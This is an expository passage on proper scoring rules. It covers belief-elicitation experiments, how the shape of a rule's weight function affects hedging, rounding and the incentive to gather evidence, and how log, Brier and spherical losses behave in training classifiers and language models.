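Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the Pittsburgh data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias toward the center. This makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but it does not show that the bias would appear in a new sample. Lehmann's *Replication* (2025) was a registered attempt to test that, but it ended with eight participants instead of the planned 140.

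In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel found far fewer false reports in a similar experiment at Ohio State University. Under the binarized rule, 96.6% of individuals correctly reported a 60% chance and 84.8% correctly reported a 50% chance. People also answered in pairs while the experimenters read their chats. Only eight of 61 pairs ever departed from a belief they had stated. Healy and Kagel attribute most errors to confusion.

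Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh interface caused part of the problem. Students there clicked on a slider and saw the stated chance in small print, while Healy and Kagel's participants typed a number. But Healy and Kagel's easiest probability questions had answers of 50% and 60%, which leave little or no room for reports to move toward the center. Their results therefore do not contradict the high rates of misreporting in Pittsburgh for chances of 20% and 80%.

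Healy and Kagel also binarized the linear rule, which rewards someone who believes 60% for reporting 100%. Nearly 90% of individuals still reported the 60% chance correctly. Many people apparently answer an easy question truthfully whatever the incentives, so the binarized quadratic rule's incentives may not be the reason for the good results under it.

People can also misreport a distribution they have been told, even when they see no payment formula. In *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (2020), Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues told 379 people in Jena that a computer would choose its auction bid at random, with every bid in a range equally likely. The participants then divided 100% among five equal parts of the range. A quadratic rule determined their payments, but they saw only advice to report truthfully. The correct answer was 20% for each part, but 72.6% of participants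 gave a different answer. The average answers were 14%, 23%, 28%, 21% and 14%.

This bias differs from the one in Pittsburgh, although both favor a center. Hedging spreads probability more evenly over the possible outcomes, whereas the people in Jena concentrated it on the middle of the range. Crosetto and colleagues also found that people who thought high bids more likely tended to bid higher themselves, so some may have believed what they reported. Some of the "false" reports in Pittsburgh may also have been honest, because people may not adopt the probability an experimenter states as their own belief.

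Online comparisons suggest that the binarized rule does no better than asking people for their beliefs without rewarding accuracy. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon) found no difference in average accuracy between the binarized rule and a flat fee when people reported probabilities that the experimenters had given them. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found systematically larger errors under the binarized rule than with no incentive for accuracy. The rule also took people more time and effort. People with better numerical skills did no better under the binarized rule, though they did under another incentivized method, so difficulty with arithmetic is unlikely to fully explain the errors.

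### Different rules show different tables

Students in Pittsburgh gave different reports under the same rule depending on whether they could see the winning chances. Experiments that compare two proper rules usually also change the numbers participants see. For example, Palfrey and Wang's students saw a smaller sure amount for a report of 50% under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic rule. A difference between their groups could therefore reflect students' reactions to particular numbers in the payment table, such as a sure amount or a possible loss, as well as how strongly each rule penalized errors.

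Binarizing all the rules would remove attitudes to money from such a comparison, but no published experiment appears to have tested a binarized logarithmic or spherical rule. Researchers have tried linear alternatives to the quadratic rule, such as Healy and Kagel's rule and the one that Eyting and Schmidt (2021) used for point predictions. The spherical score already lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve directly as a chance of winning. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so, as Healy points out, no rescaling can fit it between 0 and 1. An experimenter would have to limit the reports, for instance to between 1% and 99%. The formula 1 − ln(x)/ln(0.01), where x is the probability given to the actual outcome, would then give a valid chance of winning.

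| Report | Quadratic: right / wrong | Spherical: right / wrong | Limited logarithmic: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% / 75% | 71% / 71% | 85% / 85% |
| 70% | 91% / 51% | 92% / 39% | 92% / 74% |
| 80% | 96% / 36% | 97% / 24% | 95% / 65% |
| 90% | 99% / 19% | 99% / 11% | 98% / 50% |

Under all three binarized rules, someone who believes 80% and maximizes the overall chance of winning reports 80%, while someone who treats an 80% chance as if it were 72% reports 72%. A hedger's reports differ between the rules because they depend on the gap between the two winning chances. If v is exponential with a tolerance of 1 (the whole range from no chance to certainty), a hedger who believes 80% reports 76% under the limited logarithmic rule, 72% under the quadratic and 70% under the spherical. An experiment with all three rules could therefore help to separate hedging from a failure to weigh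 the chances correctly, which the Pittsburgh treatments could not do.

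## Small penalties, rounding and the cost of thinking

An agent that understands the payments and cares only about its expected score may still not report its exact belief, because small errors barely lower that score. As the first section showed, a report that is off by d lowers the expected score by about ½·w(p)·d², where w is the rule's weight function. The expected score peaks at the honest report, and a smooth curve is level at its peak, so the penalty grows with the square of the error, and halving the error cuts the penalty to about a quarter.

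On the common scale, where certainty in the right answer earns 1 and a 50–50 report earns 0, the quadratic rule's expected penalty for misreporting a probability by d is 4d². An error of ten percentage points lowers the expected score by 0.04, five points by 0.01, and one point by 0.0004. If certainty in the right answer pays $10, the one-point error costs less than half a cent on average.

The formula also implies that if an agent ignores losses smaller than ε, its report can be off by up to about √(2ε/w). The table shows this margin in percentage points for ε = 0.01.

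| Belief | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

An inattentive agent is therefore most careful about confident forecasts under the logarithmic rule, and about forecasts near 50% under the spherical rule.

### Flat payoffs

Researchers had noticed this weakness many times before von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) gave it a general treatment in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*. They point out that it also affects experiments that don't ask for probabilities. If people choose from a list of bets and no bet is always worse than another, each choice reveals a range of probabilities for which that bet is best. The list is then part of some proper scoring rule. When it contains many similar bets, choosing a neighbor of the best one lowers the expected payoff very little.

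Von Winterfeldt and Edwards give the example of a task in which people judge which of two objects is brighter and earn one cent for each correct answer. The best strategy is to name the first object whenever it is more than 50% likely to be the brighter one. If this probability is equally likely to take any value across many trials, someone who uses any other cutoff between 25% and 75% loses at most about 8% of the best possible earnings. Someone who picks a new cutoff at random on every trial loses about 11%. They conclude that payoffs determine the best strategy, but that people lose little by not following it.

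They add that the penalty for a misreport is smallest when a person is most uncertain, which is true of the logarithmic rule but not of the quadratic rule they use as their illustration. The quadratic rule penalizes a given error equally at every belief, and the spherical rule penalizes it most at a belief of 50%.

Flat payoffs make the penalty for errors small but don't determine the direction of those errors. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards suggest that people may respond at random, look for the simplest strategy or pursue some other goal, such as being right as often as possible. In the urn experiment by Danz and colleagues, a ten-point misreport lowered the chance of winning by only one percentage point, but something else must have drawn the reports toward the center. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards also concede that nobody had measured how flat payoffs must be before behavior changes.

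For probability estimates, they see little remedy except higher stakes. But higher stakes also increase the effect of risk aversion. Suppose someone with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $25 ignores losses of less than one cent. If the quadratic rule pays $1 more for certainty in the right answer than for a 50–50 report, carelessness can move the report by five points, and risk aversion lowers the report of a 90% belief to about 89%. If the difference is $25 instead, carelessness can move the report by only one point, but risk aversion lowers the report of a 90% belief to 68%.

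An experimenter with a limited budget can instead choose where to put the penalties. Suppose every payment must lie between 0 and a prize of 1. The gap between the two payments then lies between −1 and 1. Since w is the slope of this gap, the total weight between reports of 0 and 1 cannot exceed 2. The binarized quadratic rule spreads this total evenly, with w = 2 everywhere. Any other rule has a smaller weight somewhere, so, as Healy points out, the quadratic rule has the largest minimum weight. That makes it a cautious choice for an experimenter who doesn't know which beliefs to expect.

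### Do people become careless when errors are free?

Healy and Kagel tested two methods that ordinarily impose different penalties, the binarized quadratic rule and a price list with 100 rows. In each row of the list, a participant chooses between a bet that pays $8 if the event happens and a lottery that pays $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The experimenter draws one row at random and carries out the participant's choice in that row. Someone who believes the event has probability p should switch from the bet to the lottery when the stated chance reaches p. Switching at r instead lowers the chance of winning by ½(p − r)², which is half the penalty under the ordinary binarized quadratic rule.

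In the experiment, however, the penalties were the same, because Healy and Kagel had scaled down the quadratic rule so that its expected payment matched the list's. A pair of participants who reported 90% would have had a 55% chance of winning if they were right and a 15% chance if they were wrong. The ordinary rule would have given them 99% and 19%, a gap twice as wide. The low error rates they found under both methods on easy questions therefore don't show whether the size of the penalty matters.

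Both methods also have a constant weight function. An experimenter can vary the weight in a price list by drawing some rows more often than others, because a row's chance of being drawn determines the weight at that probability. Healy and Kagel describe such lists but don't report testing one. A newer design, the ternary price list by Healy and Greg Leo, doubles the penalty without raising the prize. It lets people bet on either outcome, so it needs only the rows from 50% upward.

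Healy and Kagel's binarized linear rule provides a more extreme test, because all its weight is at 50%. For a fair coin toss, every report gives the same 50% chance of winning, so misreporting carries no penalty. Even so, 79.7% of individuals reported 50%, compared with 84.8% under the binarized quadratic rule. Only 60 people worked under the linear rule, so the five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

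The linear rule even penalizes honesty. When an urn has a 60% chance of red, reporting 100% instead of 60% raises the chance of winning from 52% to 60%, which is worth 64 cents. Yet only two people reported 100%, and nearly everyone else truthfully reported 60%. Healy and Kagel suspect that people dislike lying.

On harder questions, knowing the incentives may help. Healy and Kagel asked pairs of participants to update a probability after seeing one marble. Of the pairs that saw no details about the payments, 73% gave a wrong answer, compared with 60% under the quadratic rule and 54% with the price list. This is weak evidence, because only 31 pairs worked without the details and almost every pair failed when there were two marbles. Based on their online experiments, Burdea and Woon similarly suggest that the quality of reported beliefs may depend less on whether a method rewards honesty in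 theory than on how easy it is to understand and how much it makes people think.

### Rounding

A person who thinks in round numbers chooses from a short list of reports, and so does a language model that states its confidence with one of a few fixed tokens. The best choice from such a list can depend on the scoring rule, as the first section's example with reports of 50% and 90% showed.

Suppose an agent with belief p considers moving from a lower report a to a higher report b. Its expected score changes by the integral of w(t)(p − t) from a to b. The change is zero when

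p = ∫ t·w(t) dt / ∫ w(t) dt,

with both integrals running from a to b. The agent should therefore switch when its belief reaches the average of the probabilities between a and b, weighted by w. Under the quadratic rule, w is constant and the switch comes at the midpoint. For reports of 50% and above, the logarithmic rule puts more weight near b and raises the threshold, while the spherical rule puts more weight near a and lowers it. Multiplying all the payments by the same number has no effect, because the factor cancels.

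An agent that can report only 50% or 95% always earns 0 on the common scale by reporting 50%. It should therefore report 95% when the expected score for that report, p·S1 + (1 − p)·S0, is positive, which happens when p exceeds −S0/(S1 − S0). Here p is the agent's probability for the event, and S1 and S0 are the scores for a 95% report if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Rule | Score for 95% if right | Score for 95% if wrong | Threshold | Expected score for 95% with a belief of 75% |
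|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.926 | −3.322 | 78.2% | −0.14 |
| Quadratic | 0.990 | −2.610 | 72.5% | 0.09 |
| Spherical | 0.995 | −2.235 | 69.2% | 0.19 |

An agent that believes an event is 75% likely reports 50% under the logarithmic rule and 95% under the other two, even though it is risk-neutral and understands the rules.

The rules differ much less on a finer list. If the agent can report any multiple of 10%, it switches from 80% to 90% at a belief of 85.5% under the logarithmic rule, 85% under the quadratic and 84.8% under the spherical. But the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty for a report of 100% that turns out wrong, so an agent that believes 99% will report 90% under that rule and 100% under the other two.

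When people must report a belief by choosing from a list of numbers, many pick the nearest one. Up to rescaling, the quadratic rule is the only smooth proper rule under which picking the nearest number is always the best choice, whatever numbers are on the list. Healy presents this theorem in *Incentive Compatible Experiments* as part of his joint work with Leo on coarse reports. An experimenter who offers only a few answers can therefore interpret each one more easily under the quadratic rule.

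An agent may also round when it is free to report any probability. Under the quadratic rule on the common scale, rounding to the nearest 10% lowers its expected score by at most 0.01. If beliefs are spread evenly, the average loss is 0.0033. An agent should round if the effort of working out a more precise number would outweigh the loss from rounding.

Rounding may explain some of the 50% reports in Palfrey and Wang's experiment, in which students forecast other people's moves in a game. With the experiment's payments, a student who ignored differences of up to one cent could report 50% for any belief between about 40% and 60% under either the logarithmic or the quadratic rule. This fits the similar share of 50% reports in those two groups. Under the linear rule, the same student would report 50% only for beliefs within about one point of 50%. But around 30% of the linear group's reports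 were also exactly 50%, so indifference to small losses cannot be the whole explanation.

### When evidence is worth its cost

Forecasters often decide how much to find out before they report. The scoring rule affects this decision, so it can change their beliefs as well as their reports.

An agent with belief p expects a score of G(p) if it reports honestly. New evidence would change its belief to some q, and it would then expect G(q). The agent cannot predict in which direction the evidence will move its belief, so the average of q equals p. The evidence is therefore worth

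average of G(q) − G(p).

The expected reward for learning is never negative, because G is convex. For small changes in belief, it is approximately ½·w(p) times the variance of q. The weight function determines both this reward and the penalty for a misreport, because an agent that skips the evidence and reports p loses as much, on average, as one that sees the evidence, believes q and still reports p.

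Suppose evidence will move a belief of 90% to either 80% or 100%, with equal probability. On the common scale, the logarithmic rule gives expected scores of G(0.8) = 0.278 and G(1) = 1, which average 0.639. Without the evidence, the agent expects G(0.9) = 0.531, so the evidence raises its expected score by 0.108. The table compares this with evidence that moves a belief of 50% to 40% or 60%.

| Belief before | Belief after | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
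|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% or 100% | 0.108 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| 50% | 40% or 60% | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.048 |

If gathering the evidence lowers the score by 0.035 in either case, an agent under the logarithmic rule investigates only when its initial belief is 90%, and an agent under the spherical rule only when it is 50%. An agent under the quadratic rule investigates in both cases. All three report what they believe, but when they start at 90%, the spherical agent reports 90% and the other two report either 80% or 100%, depending on the evidence.

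The three rules differ in how they divide the total reward of 1 for moving from a belief of 50% to certainty. The logarithmic rule gives 0.53 for moving from 50% to 90% and 0.47 for moving from 90% to certainty. The quadratic rule gives 0.64 and 0.36, and the spherical rule gives 0.68 and 0.32.

Researchers can tell a difference in effort from a difference in honesty by measuring calibration and discrimination separately. Shading reports toward 50% harms only calibration, whereas investigating improves discrimination. An agent that says 80% or 100% discriminates better, as measured by AUC, than one that always says 90%, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

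The calculation assumes that the score is the only reason to investigate, but people may also want to do a task well. In one experiment covered by Healy's survey, people paid a flat fee performed as well as people paid under the quadratic rule.

### Flipping a coin before forecasting it

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies an agent that must forecast a single coin flip. The coin has an unknown chance p of landing heads, and every value of p is equally likely at the start. Before forecasting, the agent can keep flipping the coin for as long as it likes, at a cost of c per flip. After n flips with k heads, its belief that the next flip will land heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

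The number of flips follows from the value of evidence.

1. After n flips, one more flip changes the agent's belief by an amount with a variance of about p(1 − p)/n².
2. That flip is therefore worth about p(1 − p)·w(p)/(2n²).
3. The agent stops when this value falls to c, after about √(p(1 − p)·w(p)/(2c)) flips.
4. The typical error of its estimate is then √(p(1 − p)/n), which works out to (2c·p(1 − p)/w(p))^(1/4).

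Averaging over all possible coins gives what Neyman and colleagues call the incentivization index:

Index = ∫ (x(1 − x)/w(x))^(1/4) dx, from 0 to 1.

They prove that as the cost c of each flip approaches zero, the agent's average absolute error approaches 0.95·c^(1/4) times this index. A lower index therefore means more precise forecasts. Their simulations suggest that the ranking also holds at higher costs.

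To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues scale each one so that a 50–50 report earns 0 and an agent that knows the coin's true p earns 1 on average over all coins. The table gives their index for the standard rules and the best possible one. The other columns use the formulas above with a cost of 0.0001 per flip. Errors are in percentage points.

| Rule | Index | Flips if p = 50% | Flips if p = 90% | Typical error if p = 50% | Typical error if p = 90% |
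|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.260 | 161 | 161 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Quadratic | 0.279 | 173 | 104 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Spherical | 0.296 | 184 | 76 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Optimal | 0.253 | 123 | 241 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

Under the logarithmic rule, p(1 − p)·w(p) is the same for every coin, so the agent always flips about the same number of times. When the coin is lopsided, the agent flips less under the quadratic and spherical rules and more under the optimal rule. For reports above 50%, the optimal rule's weight function is proportional to r^(1/5)/(1 − r)^(7/5), which grows faster near certainty than the logarithmic rule's. Neyman and colleagues also tested a rule with a much simpler formula, −√((1 − x)/x), where x is the probability given to the actual outcome. Its index of 0.255 is within 1% of the optimum.

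These differences are modest. With the cost in the table, the average absolute error over all coins is 2.5 points under the logarithmic rule, 2.6 under the quadratic, 2.8 under the spherical and 2.4 under the optimal rule. The error grows with the fourth root of the cost, so halving the error requires flips 16 times cheaper or payments 16 times larger. A scorer could match the logarithmic rule's precision by raising the quadratic rule's payments by about a third. On the common scale used elsewhere in this account, the three standard rules keep their order, but the logarithmic rule's advantage over the quadratic falls from about 7% to 2.5%. The optimal rule is best only on Neyman and colleagues' scale, and on the common scale its index is slightly worse than the spherical rule's.

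The ranking also depends on which errors matter most. The logarithmic rule produces lower average absolute error and lower average squared error than the quadratic and spherical rules. If the scorer weights large errors much more heavily, for instance by averaging the eighth powers of the errors, the quadratic rule does slightly better than the logarithmic rule. In the extreme case, where only the largest errors count, the optimal rule has a weight function proportional to r(1 − r), and the typical error is the same for every coin. The spherical rule is closer to this optimum than the logarithmic and quadratic rules.

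The model fits modern weather forecasting fairly well. Forecasters run a computer simulation about 5 to 100 times with slightly different starting conditions, and if it rains in 60% of the runs, they put the chance of rain near 60%. Each run is like a coin flip that takes a fixed amount of computing time.

The model probably overstates how closely people's effort follows the scoring rule, because the payoff is also flat around the best number of flips. Under the quadratic rule in the table, an agent facing a fair coin should flip it 173 times. Stopping at half that number raises its typical error from 3.8 to 5.4 points but lowers its expected earnings after costs by less than 0.01. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards cite earlier work that found the same flatness in other tasks where people decide when to stop gathering evidence.

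### Rules designed to reward effort

According to Neyman and colleagues, in 1989 Kent Osband was the first to treat a scoring rule as a way to motivate research, and Robert Clemen returned to the idea in 2002. In 2020, Jason Hartline and colleagues looked for optimal rules in a model that allows forecasts more complicated than a single yes/no probability. Their agent has only two levels of effort, whereas the coin-flipper can stop after any number of flips.

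The best rule for a single piece of evidence can differ greatly from the best rule for many coin flips. Suppose an agent believes 50%, evidence would move its belief to 40% or 60%, and no payment can exceed a prize of 1. The binarized quadratic rule makes the evidence worth 0.01. Paying the prize for naming the correct outcome makes it worth 0.10, because the agent's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. No proper rule with the same payment limits can make the evidence worth more, because this one puts all the available weight at the agent's starting belief.

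But the scorer then learns only which outcome the agent considers more likely. The rule also fails if the agent starts with a different belief. An agent that assigns an outcome 90% probability, and would move to 80% or 100% after seeing the evidence, would name the same outcome either way, so it has no incentive to gather the evidence.

A scorer can combine the two methods by asking for a probability and tossing a coin to decide how to pay. On heads, the binarized quadratic rule determines the payment, and on tails, the agent receives the prize if the outcome it rated more likely occurs. Reporting its true belief is still the agent's only best strategy. The evidence at 50% is now worth 0.055, more than five times its value under the quadratic rule alone, but the penalty for a small misreport that stays on the same side of 50% is half as large.

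## What the shape of the loss does in supervised training

In supervised training, an algorithm runs a machine-learning model on many examples with known outcomes and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its average loss. The model doesn't choose what to report, as a human forecaster does. The loss is usually a proper score with the sign reversed. Engineers call the logarithmic version log loss or cross-entropy, and the quadratic version squared loss or Brier loss.

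### Why all strictly proper losses have the same target

Suppose it rains on 70% of the days with a certain pattern of pressure and humidity. With unlimited data, a model's average score on those days equals the expected score of an agent that believes 70% and gives the same report. Under every strictly proper rule, this average is highest when the model reports 70%. If the model can give each weather pattern its own report, training can maximize all these averages at once, so the best reports are the true frequencies under any strictly proper rule.

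As Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, this requires the true probabilities to be within the family of models that training searches. It also requires enough data and an algorithm that finds the best parameters. Real training rarely meets all these conditions, and when any of them fails, the rule's weight function w affects the result.

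### The pull on a confident mistake

A model for yes/no events usually computes a raw output z, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function r = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training moves z in proportion to the slope of the score in z. The slope in the report is w(r)(y − r), and the report changes with z at the rate r(1 − r), so

pull on z = w(r)(y − r)·r(1 − r).

Under log loss, w(r) cancels the last factor and leaves y − r. The table shows the size of the pull when the event did not happen, using the losses' usual formulas. The Brier score (y − r)² has w = 2, half the weight of the quadratic reward in the first section.

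| Report | Log loss | Brier loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

Under the Brier and spherical losses, training barely corrects a confident mistake. The sigmoid is so flat at extreme reports that a small change in its input z hardly changes the report, so the gradient with respect to z nearly vanishes. Raising the learning rate does not solve this because it scales every adjustment equally. Even on the common scale, when a report of 99% is wrong, the gradient of the log loss is 18 times as large as that of the Brier loss and 41 times as large as that of the spherical loss.

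A strong pull is harmful if the apparent mistake is really a wrong label or a rare surprise, and under log loss a few bad labels can dominate training. Suppose a model gives 99% to an event that the data wrongly record as not having happened. Compared with a correctly labeled example in which the model gave 60% to an event that happened, this example pulls two and a half times as hard under log loss, a tenth as hard under the Brier loss, and a twenty-fifth as hard under the spherical loss.

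A weaker pull doesn't help much when wrong labels are common. Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits after changing 40% of the training labels at random. On correctly labeled test images, the expected calibration error was 0.39 with cross-entropy and 0.35 with a variant of the quadratic loss. Accuracy was about 92% with both. Strict propriety explains most of the error. Only 60% of the training labels still showed the true digit, so a model that learned the label probabilities perfectly would report 60% for answers that were nearly always right. Training on the mean absolute error, which amounts to the improper linear rule, gave a calibration error of only 0.03, because this rule favors extreme reports and these usually went to the true digit.

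Engineers can also avoid the vanishing pull by replacing the sigmoid. If the model converts its raw output z into a reported probability r so that z = G′(r), the difference between the rule's scores for the two outcomes, then r changes with z at the rate 1/w(r), and the pull becomes y − r under every rule. Statisticians call this conversion the canonical link. For log loss it is the sigmoid. For the quadratic rule it is linear, but Buja and colleagues point out that squared loss with a linear output often produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

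### Models that cannot match the truth

Even perfect optimization can produce different reports if the model is too simple. Consider a model with one parameter that has to report r for one kind of question and r² for another. The two kinds are equally common, and their true rates are 90% and 50%. No value of r fits both, since r = 0.9 gives 81% for the second kind. The best compromise satisfies

w(r)(0.9 − r) + 2r·w(r²)(0.5 − r²) = 0,

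where the factor 2r is the rate at which the second report changes with r. The model settles where its weighted errors balance.

| Rule | Report for the 90% questions | Report for the 50% questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 77.9% | 60.7% |
| Quadratic | 76.6% | 58.7% |
| Spherical | 75.5% | 57.0% |

The logarithmic rule puts more weight on extreme probabilities, so the model gets closer to 90% but has a larger error on the other questions. The spherical rule does the opposite. More data would not change these numbers, but a second parameter would let the model report 90% and 50% under all three rules.

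Buja and colleagues explain the weight function w in terms of decisions. Someone who acts only if the reported probability is above a cutoff c incurs a loss of c if they act and the event doesn't happen, and a loss of 1 − c if they don't act and it does. Every proper loss is a mixture of these losses over all possible cutoffs, and w(c) is the weight on cutoff c. A limited model therefore makes its most accurate decisions at the cutoffs where w is large.

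In the toy model, someone with a cutoff of 60% should act on the first kind of question but not on the second. The quadratic and spherical reports lead to the right decision for both, but the logarithmic report of 60.7% leads to needless action on the second kind. With a cutoff of 77%, only the logarithmic rule leads to the right decisions. Buja and colleagues therefore recommend "tailoring" the loss by concentrating its weight near the decision cutoff. David Hand and Veronica Vinciotti had done the equivalent in 2003 by giving extra weight to observations whose estimated probabilities were near the cutoff.

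Tailoring should help most with simple models, such as linear ones, and least with flexible ones. Buja and colleagues apply this reasoning to boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Its loss has a weight of 1/(r(1 − r))^(3/2), which puts more weight on extreme probabilities than log loss does. In the toy model, this loss would give reports of 78.7% and 62.0%. They suggest that boosting works well in spite of this loss, because a model flexible enough to fit most patterns can be accurate on some cases without losing much accuracy on others.

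Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea in *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks*. Researchers who estimate a treatment's effect from observational data often divide by each person's estimated probability of receiving the treatment, so a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 can badly distort the result. Plaud and colleagues match the loss's curvature to the error in the final estimate and derive the canonical link for the new loss. On standard benchmarks, their loss consistently outperformed log loss.

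When a loss adds up several scores, weighting them equally is not a safe default either. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, studied models that estimate a quantity from simpler ones, each with its own score, as one can calculate a variance from the average value and the average squared value. In most of their simulations, increasing the weight on one score moved the final estimate steadily in one direction, and the best estimate often came from giving one score no weight.

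Making a model more flexible does not remove every difference between forecasts trained with different losses. Wessel and colleagues trained increasingly flexible models to forecast wind speeds in the United Kingdom, and none gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Adding a penalty for miscalibrated extremes improved those forecasts but made forecasts of ordinary winds less well calibrated. They also note that a loss can favor a more informative forecast over a better calibrated one.

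### Finite data and overfitting

Small samples alone do not make different rules lead to different reports. If an event happened in k of n similar cases and the model has a separate parameter for those cases, the best report is k/n under every strictly proper rule, because w(r) multiplies all the errors equally.

A large network can fit nearly every training example separately, as if each group had a single case. Then k/n is either 0 or 1, so every strictly proper loss pushes the network toward certainty on the training examples, even if the outcomes were partly random. Some losses do this faster than others. When the network is nearly certain of the right answer, the size of the gradient with respect to z is about 1 − r under log loss, but it shrinks in proportion to (1 − r)² under the Brier and spherical losses. With simple gradient descent, cutting 1 − r to a tenth of its value therefore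 takes about ten times as many steps under log loss and a hundred times as many under the other two. Long training may therefore cause more overconfidence under log loss.

Engineers counter this by stopping training early, or by temperature scaling, which divides all the raw outputs by one number fitted on separate data. In Sarkar's experiment with correctly labeled digits, the calibration error was 0.038 after training with cross-entropy and 0.055 after training with the Brier loss. Temperature scaling removed most of this difference, reducing the errors to 0.021 and 0.023. The comparison is weak because Sarkar trained each network only five times and kept the version with the best log loss on validation data, which may have favored cross-entropy. *h-calibration* (2025) compared the two losses for recalibrating classifiers after training and found neither consistently better across 17 measures.

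### Squared loss in classifiers

Cross-entropy became the standard loss for classifiers without much evidence that it was better than squared loss. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) compared the two on 28 combinations of network and task, covering text, speech and images. Squared loss gave equal or better accuracy in 22 of them. The differences were usually small, but one text classifier was right 73.2% of the time with squared loss and 69.4% with cross-entropy, while one image classifier was right 74.6% of the time with squared loss and 77.0% with cross-entropy. Most of the other training settings came from earlier work that had tuned them for cross-entropy, which strengthens the result.

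Hui and Belkin applied squared loss to the networks' raw outputs rather than to probabilities. They removed the softmax, the version of the sigmoid for more than two classes, because it seemed to impede training. This fits the vanishing pull in the table above. They also increased the learning rate and, for tasks with 42 or more classes, rescaled the loss. They measured only how often the highest output was correct and did not study calibration.

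*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) argues that squared loss is a natural choice for calibration because its ideal raw output is the probability itself, whereas under cross-entropy it is the log-odds. But a sigmoid converts log-odds into a probability exactly, so this difference alone gives squared loss no advantage. In *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023), Hui, Belkin and Wright added the average squared loss over the wrong classes to cross-entropy. The combined loss gave significantly better calibration than either loss alone.

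### Language models trained on other proper losses

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training usually uses log loss because the Brier and spherical losses also need the probabilities of all the texts that did not occur, which are too many for any computer to add up. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by applying the losses to each token separately.

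When Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarization models from scratch, the models trained with log loss learned fastest and performed best, followed by those trained with the spherical loss and then the Brier loss. They suggest that log loss has an advantage early in training because its gradient is larger. This is consistent with a calculation for an untrained model that gives the same probability to each of 32,000 tokens, roughly the size of their translation vocabulary. The gradient on the correct token's logit has a magnitude of about 1 under log loss, 0.006 under the spherical loss and 0.00006 under the Brier loss, which matches the ranking in the experiments. But gradient size may not fully explain the results, because optimizers that rescale each update reduce this gap and the training settings came from work with log loss.

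The ranking of the losses changed for models already trained with log loss. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 17.6 after fine-tuning with log loss, 20.9 with the Brier loss and 21.0 with the spherical loss.

In a smaller translation model, switching to the Brier or spherical loss improved both the Brier and spherical scores but made the logarithmic score much worse. So the models assigned different probabilities under different proper losses, even though all the losses have the same ideal solution. Better translations do not show which probabilities were more honest, and Shao and colleagues did not measure calibration.

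They also give an example of how little the bounded losses penalize false certainty. Suppose one of 100 labels has a probability of 90.1% and each of the others has 0.1%. Compared with an honest report, a model that reports 100% for that label loses only about 0.0001 points in expected spherical score and 0.01 in expected Brier score, but its expected logarithmic score is minus infinity.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared training objectives for eight base models on 27 benchmarks. On tasks where the base model was already strong, objectives that give less weight to low-probability tokens consistently beat log loss, while log loss was better where the base model was weak. One of the objectives that beat log loss was the linear rule, which is improper, so a loss can lead to better answers even if it does not reward honest probabilities.

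### Training the confidence that a model states

Log loss is proper for a model's next-token probabilities, which are different from confidence the model states in words, such as "I am 90% sure." *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning generally made these ratings less accurate. In one case, standard fine-tuning raised their Brier score by 14.7 points, where a higher score is worse.

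Results are better when the token is itself the outcome to predict, so that its probability is the forecast. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to predict users' next "likes" lowered its calibration error to 0.0056. But more training does not always make token-based confidence more useful. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones could fall by up to 0.29 from one pass through the data to the next.

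To train stated confidence directly, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply a Brier score to the tokens that express it.

1. The model answers a question and begins to state its confidence as a percentage.
2. The method reads the model's probabilities for the 101 tokens from 0 to 100 and rescales them to add up to 1. Let q_i be the resulting probability of stating i%.
3. It checks whether the answer was correct (y = 1) or not (y = 0).
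4. The loss is the sum of q_i(y − i/100)² over all 101 tokens, which is the expected Brier score of the stated number.

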